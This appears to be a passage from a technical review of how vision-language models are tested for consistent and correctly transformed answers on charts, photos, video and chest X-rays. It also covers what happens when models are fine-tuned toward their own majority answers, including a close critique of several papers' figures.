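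The two edits have to be applied separately. Suppose a model's reading is 1.2 times the true value plus 10, so it reads 58 when the true value is 40. If one edit doubles the value and adds 50, the true value becomes 130 and the model reads 166. Doubling 58 and adding 50 also gives 166, so the combined test misses the error, although either edit alone would have exposed it.

### Mixed-up labels

Confusion between labels is harder to catch. If a model always mistakes A for B and B for A, swapping the two labels in the chart doesn't expose the error, because the wrong answer also swaps, as a consistent answer should. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest rotating the labels instead, so that A becomes B, B becomes C and so on. If the correct answer was A, the model said B, so a consistent answer after the rotation would be C. But the correct answer is now B, which the model reads as A, and this mismatch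 exposes the error.

Rotation can also miss errors. A model that attaches each value to the next label along will still be one label off after the rotation, so it passes the test.

With six labels, there are 720 ways to match true labels to the labels a model reports. A swap can't detect 48 of these, and a rotation can't detect six. In an experiment with 150 charts, swapping exposed 5.3% of label errors and rotation exposed 44.0%. Khanbayov and Kurban say this eightfold gain matches the prediction, since 48/6 = 8.

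The match is a coincidence, because the theory gives no reason to expect a ratio of eight between detection rates. The numbers 48 and 6 count the possible mappings that escape a swap and a rotation, including the correct one in each case. Of the 719 wrong mappings, 47 escape a swap and 5 escape a rotation. If they were all equally common and the test checked every label, a swap would expose 93% of them and a rotation 99%, so the detection rates would differ by a factor of only 1.06.

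Rotation still exposed far more errors than the swap, about 66 against eight. One possible reason is that a rotation moves every label, while a swap moves only two. If neither the correct answer nor the model's answer is among those two, the model's answer should stay the same and does, so the swap doesn't expose the error.

### How many near-unanimous errors did the edits catch?

Khanbayov and Kurban tested the method on REND-EQUIV, a set of charts that pairs restyled drawings with edited ones based on the same data. The main test used the 97 near-unanimous errors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B made on the set's 900 items. Before taking the measurements, they predicted how well each kind of edit would expose these errors.

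| Edit | Prediction | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom in, leaving the answer unchanged | None | 13 of 97 |
| Swap two labels | Almost none | 2 of 31 |
| Delete the largest value | Some | 4 of 24 |
| Add a constant | Most | 48 of 64 |
| Multiply by a constant | Most | 57 of 64 |

As predicted, the edits to numbers exposed far more errors than the others. Zooming exposed a few because real misreadings aren't perfectly repeatable. The zooming row is a weak test of the theory, since the 97 errors were chosen for their stability under similar changes. The researchers therefore sorted 200 other wrong answers by hand, without using agreement. The edits exposed 92% of the straight-line errors and 30% of the label errors.

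They then combined up to three edits per item into one equivariance score and compared it with other methods. For a fair comparison, they set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 14% of correct answers.

| Score | Model calls per item | Near-unanimous errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariance | 4 | 52 of 97 (53.6%) |
| Token probability | 1 | 25 of 97 (25.8%) |
| Semantic entropy from resampling | 9 | 10 of 39 (25.6%) |
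| Agreement from resampling | 9 | 9 of 39 (23.1%) |
| Agreement over restyled charts | 9 | 0 of 97 |
| Restyling and rewording together | 13 | 0 of 10 |

Equivariance tests caught about twice as many errors as the best alternative. Restyling the charts caught none, but that follows from the selection, which included only errors with high agreement. Restyling and rewording together also caught none. The selection didn't guarantee that result, but it rests on only ten items, and a method that catches one error in five would miss all ten about 11% of the time.

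A false-alarm rate of 14% is substantial. The model answered about 627 items correctly, so the test would flag roughly 88 of those answers while catching 52 near-unanimous errors. The rate is also uncertain. At the score's standard threshold, the paper reports 14% for all three rounds of data but 4% for two of them. Both figures can be right only if the remaining round had a rate of about 34%.

Results for two other models were similar. Equivariance combined with agreement caught 58% of near-unanimous errors for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 53% for InternVL2-8B.

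### What the edits still missed

At least one edit produced a mismatch for 69 of the 97 errors, and no edit exposed the other 28. The combined score flagged only 52 of the 69. Flagging an item whenever any edit produces a mismatch would catch all 69, but it would also cause more false alarms.

The successes were also concentrated in pie charts. At its standard threshold, the score caught all 37 near-unanimous errors on pie charts, but only 14 of the 60 (23%) on other charts. It caught one of 30 on grouped bar charts, probably because many of those errors were mixed-up labels.

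Doubling every value in a pie chart leaves the slices unchanged. If the values aren't printed on the chart, a model can't see from the picture that the answer has doubled. The test would then flag any numerical answer, including a sensible estimate, so the perfect result on pie charts is weaker evidence than it looks.

How well an edit exposes errors also depends on the model. Swapping labels exposed 6.5% of the relevant errors for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but 52.5% for InternVL2-8B. InternVL2-8B's mistakes included more label confusion of the kind a swap could expose. A set of edits that works for one model may therefore miss many errors in another.

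The paper is inconsistent about which score ranks all answers better. In the text, agreement over restyled charts has a higher AUROC than equivariance, but in the table agreement has 0.788 and equivariance has 0.881. The value for agreement is probably right, because the paper repeats it when reporting that combining the two scores raises AUROC from 0.788 to 0.906. The table's summary of the risk-coverage curve is also better for equivariance (0.064 against 0.077, where lower is better). The text is therefore more likely to be wrong than the table, although the 0.881 has not been independently checked.

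### When the data behind a chart are missing

An edit like doubling requires the numbers behind the chart, which researchers must first recover if the chart is real. Khanbayov and Kurban used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the data from charts in ChartQA, a public set of real examples, then redrew each chart once with the original values and once with doubled values. Extraction succeeded for 218 of 230 suitable charts. GPT-4o's answers failed to double on 47.5% of these charts and Claude Sonnet 4's on 22.0%.

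These rates don't show how many errors the test caught. GPT-4o was wrong on only 38.7% of the charts, so at least 19 of its flagged answers must have been correct. Some questions asked for a count, which shouldn't double when the data values double, but there were too few of these questions to explain that many flagged correct answers.

### Photographs and video

Outside charts, it is often easier to change the question than the picture. Bhattacharya and colleagues, whose results for sound combined both kinds of change, also tested five vision-language models on questions about where objects are. Bhattacharya and colleagues make some versions that should keep the answer, for example by adding noise and rewording the question. Other versions should change it, usually because the question asks about the opposite relation, such as "behind" in place of "in front of". If $p$ is the share of replies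 that keep the original answer when they should, and $r$ the share that change it when they should, the score is

$$u = -\ln p - \ln r$$

If a model never changes its answer, $p = 1$ and $r = 0$, so the score is infinite and the method rejects the answer. Scoring by agreement alone would have given that answer the highest possible rating.

The method's AUROC averaged 0.86 on one set of questions and 0.88 on the other, while the best competing method on each averaged 0.69 and 0.62. The sets are small, with 143 and 100 questions, and Qwen2.5-VL answered 95% of the smaller set correctly, so its AUROC of 0.92 there is based on about five errors. Sixteen altered versions per question were enough for a stable score. The method works only for multiple-choice questions, and it can't catch a model that always reverses the relation, for the same reason as in the mirror test.

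Researchers can also run the test by changing the numbers given in the question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for sizes, speeds and accelerations in videos. Each question supplies a real measurement, such as the width of a ball, because a video alone doesn't show how large the scene is. Multiplying every supplied length, speed and acceleration by 20 makes the correct answer 20 times as large, without any change to the video.

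The slope of the response is 1 if the answer grows in proportion to the supplied measurements and 0 if it doesn't change. The median slopes ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. With a slope of 0.7, multiplying the measurements by ten multiplies the answer by only about five. The models responded least to ordinary internet footage and usually most to clips with the background removed, which suggests that familiar scenes shift their answers towards familiar sizes.

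A model can have a good slope and still give wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest median slope, 0.94, but the second-lowest accuracy at the true scale. This can happen because, under Khanbayov and Kurban's formula, a model that always overestimates by 30% has a slope of exactly 1.

The test is also easy to get wrong. Some questions supply both an object's size and the distance to the camera. When Tan, Feng and colleagues rescaled only the object's size on these questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's median slope was 0.14. When they rescaled both, it was 0.76. Rescaling only the object's size makes the supplied numbers contradict each other, so the question has no correct answer.

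Editing the contents of a photograph carries a similar risk. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses image generators to make edits such as replacing seagulls with pigeons. Because the generators sometimes alter other things too, a second program outlines the intended region and checks that the picture changed enough inside it and very little outside. Even a clean edit is useful only for questions whose answers it should change. Replacing the seagulls with pigeons should change the answer to "What birds are these?" but not to "How many birds are there?"

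## What happens when a model is trained to be consistent?

Most of the models discussed so far were not trained to answer perturbed versions of a query in the same way. Such training is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Researchers can collect a model's replies to several versions of a query and fine-tune the model to give the most common reply to all of them. But agreement then rises because the training rewards it, whether or not the answers improve.

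Suppose a model sees eight drawings each of a bar chart and a scatter plot, and the correct answer for both charts is "South". It answers "South" on six drawings of the bar chart. On the scatter plot, it answers "South" on three and "Site D" on five. Agreement, the share of drawings that get the majority answer, is 0.75 for the bar chart, where the majority is right, and 0.625 for the scatter plot, where it is wrong, so agreement ranks the two correctly. If training on majority answers works perfectly, the model will answer "South" on every drawing of the bar chart and "Site D" on every drawing of the scatter plot. Agreement will then be 1 for both, although the scatter plot answer is still wrong.

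Perfect consistency training would make a single reply as accurate as the majority vote, without changing the vote itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would gain about six percentage points on the redrawn charts, but every remaining error would be stable. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that such training also concentrates the errors on fewer answers, so a 1/L threshold measured before training would no longer be safe.

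The labels also tend to be least reliable where they change the model most. When all eight replies already agree, the label only reinforces the answer the model already gives. Training has more effect when the replies are split, but on the redrawn charts the majority answer was wrong much more often in those cases. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a text model, whose most common answer was less likely to be correct when it received fewer votes.

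Repeating the process can reinforce errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens in text models rewarded for matching their own majority answer. If that answer is wrong, the reward makes it more common, which gives it a larger majority in the next round. Wrong majorities were much more frequent on harder questions. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), earlier work found that this kind of training can raise accuracy at first and then collapse.

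### Fine-tuning on majority answers about charts

Khanbayov and Kurban tried the method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They labelled 250 bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line and scatter charts with the model's own majority answers over eight drawings. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested it on 100 held-out pie charts and charts with a logarithmic axis. The table shows the changes in percentage points over five runs, three of which used the same charts.

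| Run | Vote, training types | Vote, held-out types | One drawing, training types | One drawing, held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts A, run 1 | −6.4 | −27.2 | −3.8 | −18.8 |
| Charts A, run 2 | −4.4 | −18.8 | +0.6 | −10.5 |
| Charts A, run 3 | −3.6 | −10.4 | +1.0 | −8.4 |
| Charts B | −21.2 | −24.0 | −11.4 | −12.8 |
| Charts C | −10.4 | −18.5 | −5.1 | −12.1 |

The accuracy of the vote fell in every run, on both the training types and the held-out ones, and always by more than the accuracy of a single drawing. One would expect this if the replies became more alike, since voting can't help when every drawing gets the same answer.

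But more uniform replies can't explain why the vote became less accurate, because the vote changes only when the most common answer changes. The model may have learned a faulty way of reading charts from the wrong labels and applied it to new chart types. Or fine-tuning on a few hundred similar charts may have damaged its chart reading in general, which could happen even with correct labels. None of the five runs used correct labels, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

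Scatter plots provide some evidence that wrong labels matter. The majority answer was wrong most often on these charts, and the original model got only 20% to 32% of single drawings right. Accuracy stayed roughly level in the three runs on the same charts but fell to 0% to 6% in the other two.

It is less clear how training affects agreement as a signal. According to a figure caption, agreement on held-out charts rose in every run, but the detailed results include only its AUROC, which rose by 0.009 to 0.100 on held-out types and fell by 0.014 to 0.124 on training types. A higher AUROC means that agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better, though Khanbayov and Kurban interpret the rise as a sign that the model had become more self-consistent. Agreement therefore became slightly better at ranking answers on held-out types and worse on training types. Even on the held-out charts,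 higher agreement combined with lower accuracy means that agreement overstated accuracy by more than before, so a threshold chosen before training would probably accept more wrong answers.

The finding that accuracy fell is more reliable than the size of the fall. If each of the 100 held-out charts counted once, the changes in the vote would be whole percentage points. Most aren't, so the researchers may have excluded some charts. They also tested only one model, one set of training settings and one chart generator.

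In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small vision-language model also became less accurate when repeatedly fine-tuned on its own consensus answers. The paper suggests that the model's samples were too similar, so training reinforced its early mistakes.

### Why a similar method raised scores elsewhere

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, report gains from training on consensus answers. They give their main model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, 16 versions of each query, with changes such as image blur or rotation and typos in the question. For each token of the answer, they average the model's probabilities over all versions and choose the most probable token. They then fine-tune the model on the resulting answer, for at most three rounds of six small steps, and restore the original weights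 before the next question.

The average score over nine benchmarks rose from 43.8 to 48.3 with averaging alone, and to 50.3 with training as well. Most of the gain came from three benchmarks on which the original model had scored close to zero:

| Benchmarks | Original model | Averaging only | Averaging and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-VQA, GQA and COCO Captions | 3.0 | 11.7 | 21.1 |
| The other six | 64.2 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
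| All nine | 43.8 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

The original model scored zero on OCR-VQA and GQA, where an answer must match the reference word for word. The form of its answers was probably partly responsible, since another small model, Ovis2-1B, scored 74.3 on OCR-VQA. Scores on COCO Captions also depend on how closely the wording of a description matches a reference. Training may therefore have raised scores on these three benchmarks largely by changing how the model phrased its answers.

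On the other six benchmarks, training removed most of the gain from averaging. When Kaya and colleagues added training, five of the six scores fell, and the sixth, ChartQA, rose by 0.6 points. These differences are small, with standard errors of about 1.4 points on each score, but they give little reason to think that training on consensus answers improves a model that already does well.

Khanbayov and Kurban contrast their result with gains on natural images, but the type of image can't be the whole explanation, because the nine benchmarks include ChartQA, which consists of charts. On ChartQA, SmolVLM2-2.2B improved from 74.2 to 76.7, while the smallest model in the family, with 256 million parameters, fell from 65.1 to 55.1. Averaging had already lowered the small model's score to 59.4, so the training labels were worse than its original answers. Worse labels don't explain the fall on the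 redrawn charts, where the majority answer was better than a single reply before training.

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably that Kaya and colleagues restore the weights after each question, so a wrong label affects only one answer. Khanbayov and Kurban train one model on all 250 charts and test it on others, so a mistake learned from one chart can affect answers about other charts. They also train for longer and use majority votes, which discard the probabilities that Kaya and colleagues average. The models and perturbations differ as well, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

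### Adjusting the model for one question

*Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues) also adjusts the model separately for each question, but its goal is consistency. One part of the training objective makes the model's output probabilities more similar across several versions of the question or image, and the other trains the model towards its most common answer. The main variant measures how similar the answers are after each training step and keeps the step where they are most similar.

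After training, consistency rose by an average of 24 percentage points and accuracy by 3 across five models and the three tasks from *MM-R3*, which use rephrased questions, restyled images and hidden objects. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Model and task | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, rephrasing | 65.8% | 93.6% | 66.7% | 72.1% |
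| Qwen2-VL, restyling | 61.7% | 99.1% | 21.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, hidden objects | 34.6% | 99.5% | 29.1% | 30.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, rephrasing | 48.6% | 79.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, restyling | 19.0% | 33.9% | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, hidden objects | 65.6% | 72.1% | 16.1% | 31.0% |

After adjustment, Qwen2-VL gave consistent answers to almost every restyled image, but only 23% of its answers were correct. With so little variation in consistency, it can hardly be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers may be nearly right, because the accuracy measure compares spelling while the consistency measure compares meaning.

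One published example shows a television studio in four visual styles. Before adjustment, the model called it a living room twice, an office once and a studio once. Afterwards, it called all four a living room, so the adjustment removed the only answer that was close to correct. In another example, the model read a road sign correctly for two of three questions, and the adjustment corrected its answer to the third.

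The new consistency extends to versions that weren't used for the adjustment. When Chou and colleagues adjusted Qwen2-VL on separately generated restylings and tested it on the benchmark's own, consistency rose to 96.0%, while accuracy was 21.4%. A user who checks the adjusted model with fresh perturbations would therefore see stable answers that are mostly wrong.

Adjustment doesn't always lower accuracy, however. On ordinary OK-VQA questions, it raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 54.1% to 58.6% and lowered LLaVA-1.5's from 55.1% to 54.0%. Training on correct answers can produce much higher accuracy at a similar level of consistency. On hidden objects, conventional fine-tuning with labelled examples brought LLaVA-1.5 to 75.0% consistency and 63.9% accuracy, about twice the accuracy it reached through adjustment.

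### Training X-ray models to ignore wording

A model can also become consistent by ignoring its input. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, first trained MedGemma-4B only to give the same "yes" and "no" probabilities for a question and its paraphrase. It learned to answer "yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. To prevent this, they added a term that rewards correct answers:

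$$\text{loss} = \text{difference between paraphrases} + \lambda \times \text{error on the correct answer}$$

$\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. A model that always says "yes" gives the same output for every paraphrase, but the combined objective penalizes it whenever the correct answer is "no". Training with this objective reduced the flip rate on 158 MIMIC-CXR questions from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 82.3%. Unlike the self-training methods, this one requires labelled data.

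Accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. *PSF-Med* compares MedGemma fine-tuned in five middle layers with MedGemma fine-tuned in all 34. On VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset, 12.7% of paraphrases changed the original model's answer, compared with 8.5% after middle-layer training and 5.8% after all-layer training. Accuracy was 57.2% for the original model, 74.7% after middle-layer training and 53.5% after all-layer training, so the most consistent version was the least accurate.

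### Does the training reduce use of the image?

*Consistent but Dangerous*, the study that sorted X-ray answers into four groups, also tested fine-tuned models. From its published counts, we can calculate the share of consistent answers that stay the same when the X-ray is removed. The last column gives the same share for all answers, consistent or not.

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning | Flip rate | Consistent answers unchanged without the X-ray | All answers unchanged |
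|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, MIMIC-CXR | None | 42.9% | 25 of 56 (45%) | 55% |
| | Middle layers | 20.4% | 57 of 78 (73%) | 65% |
| | All layers | 4.1% | 77 of 94 (82%) | 81% |
| MedGemma, PadChest | None | 81.7% | 78 of 158 (49%) | 43% |
| | Middle layers | 43.6% | 463 of 486 (95%) | 72% |
| | All layers | 23.8% | 523 of 656 (80%) | 79% |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | None | 30.8% | 51 of 54 (94%) | 79% |
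| | Yes | 21.8% | 44 of 61 (72%) | 68% |
| LLaVA-Rad, PadChest | None | 1.5% | 721 of 721 (100%) | 99% |
| | Yes | 25.4% | 327 of 546 (60%) | 65% |

As MedGemma became more consistent on MIMIC-CXR, a larger share of its consistent answers stayed the same when the X-ray was removed. Training could have raised this share from 45% towards 55% just by making inconsistent answers consistent, without changing how any answer depended on the X-ray. But the share reached 73% and then 82%, so the fine-tuned versions do seem to rely more on the question. It also rose on PadChest, but was higher there with middle-layer training than with all-layer training.

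After the same kind of training, LLaVA-Rad changed in the opposite direction. On both datasets, fewer of its consistent answers stayed the same when the X-ray was removed. The evidence therefore does not show that consistency training always reduces use of the image. The models' different starting points may partly explain the contrast, since nearly all of LLaVA-Rad's consistent answers already stayed the same without the X-ray before training, leaving little room for an increase.

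A model that depends more on the image isn't necessarily better. On PadChest, fine-tuned LLaVA-Rad gave 219 answers that were consistent but changed when the X-ray was removed, and all 219 were wrong. Its overall accuracy fell from 82.6% to 61.7%. Although the training was meant to make the model more consistent, its flip rate on PadChest rose from 1.5% to 25.4%. The flip rate fell on MIMIC-CXR, but the study doesn't report accuracy for each group of answers on that dataset, so it is unclear whether the added dependence on the X-ray helped.

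Sadanandan and Behzadan propose rewarding consistency only when the answer differs from the one the model gives without the image. This would discourage a model from ignoring the X-ray, but it would also withhold the reward from correct answers the model could have guessed, such as most of the "yes" answers on PadChest.

An intervention that involves no training suggests that consistency and use of the image can improve together. *PSF-Med* identifies a feature in MedGemma's activations that responds to how a question is framed, such as whether it asks if a finding is present or can be ruled out. Holding that feature at a fixed value while the model answered reduced the flip rate by a relative 31% and accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The model also relied less on its language prior.
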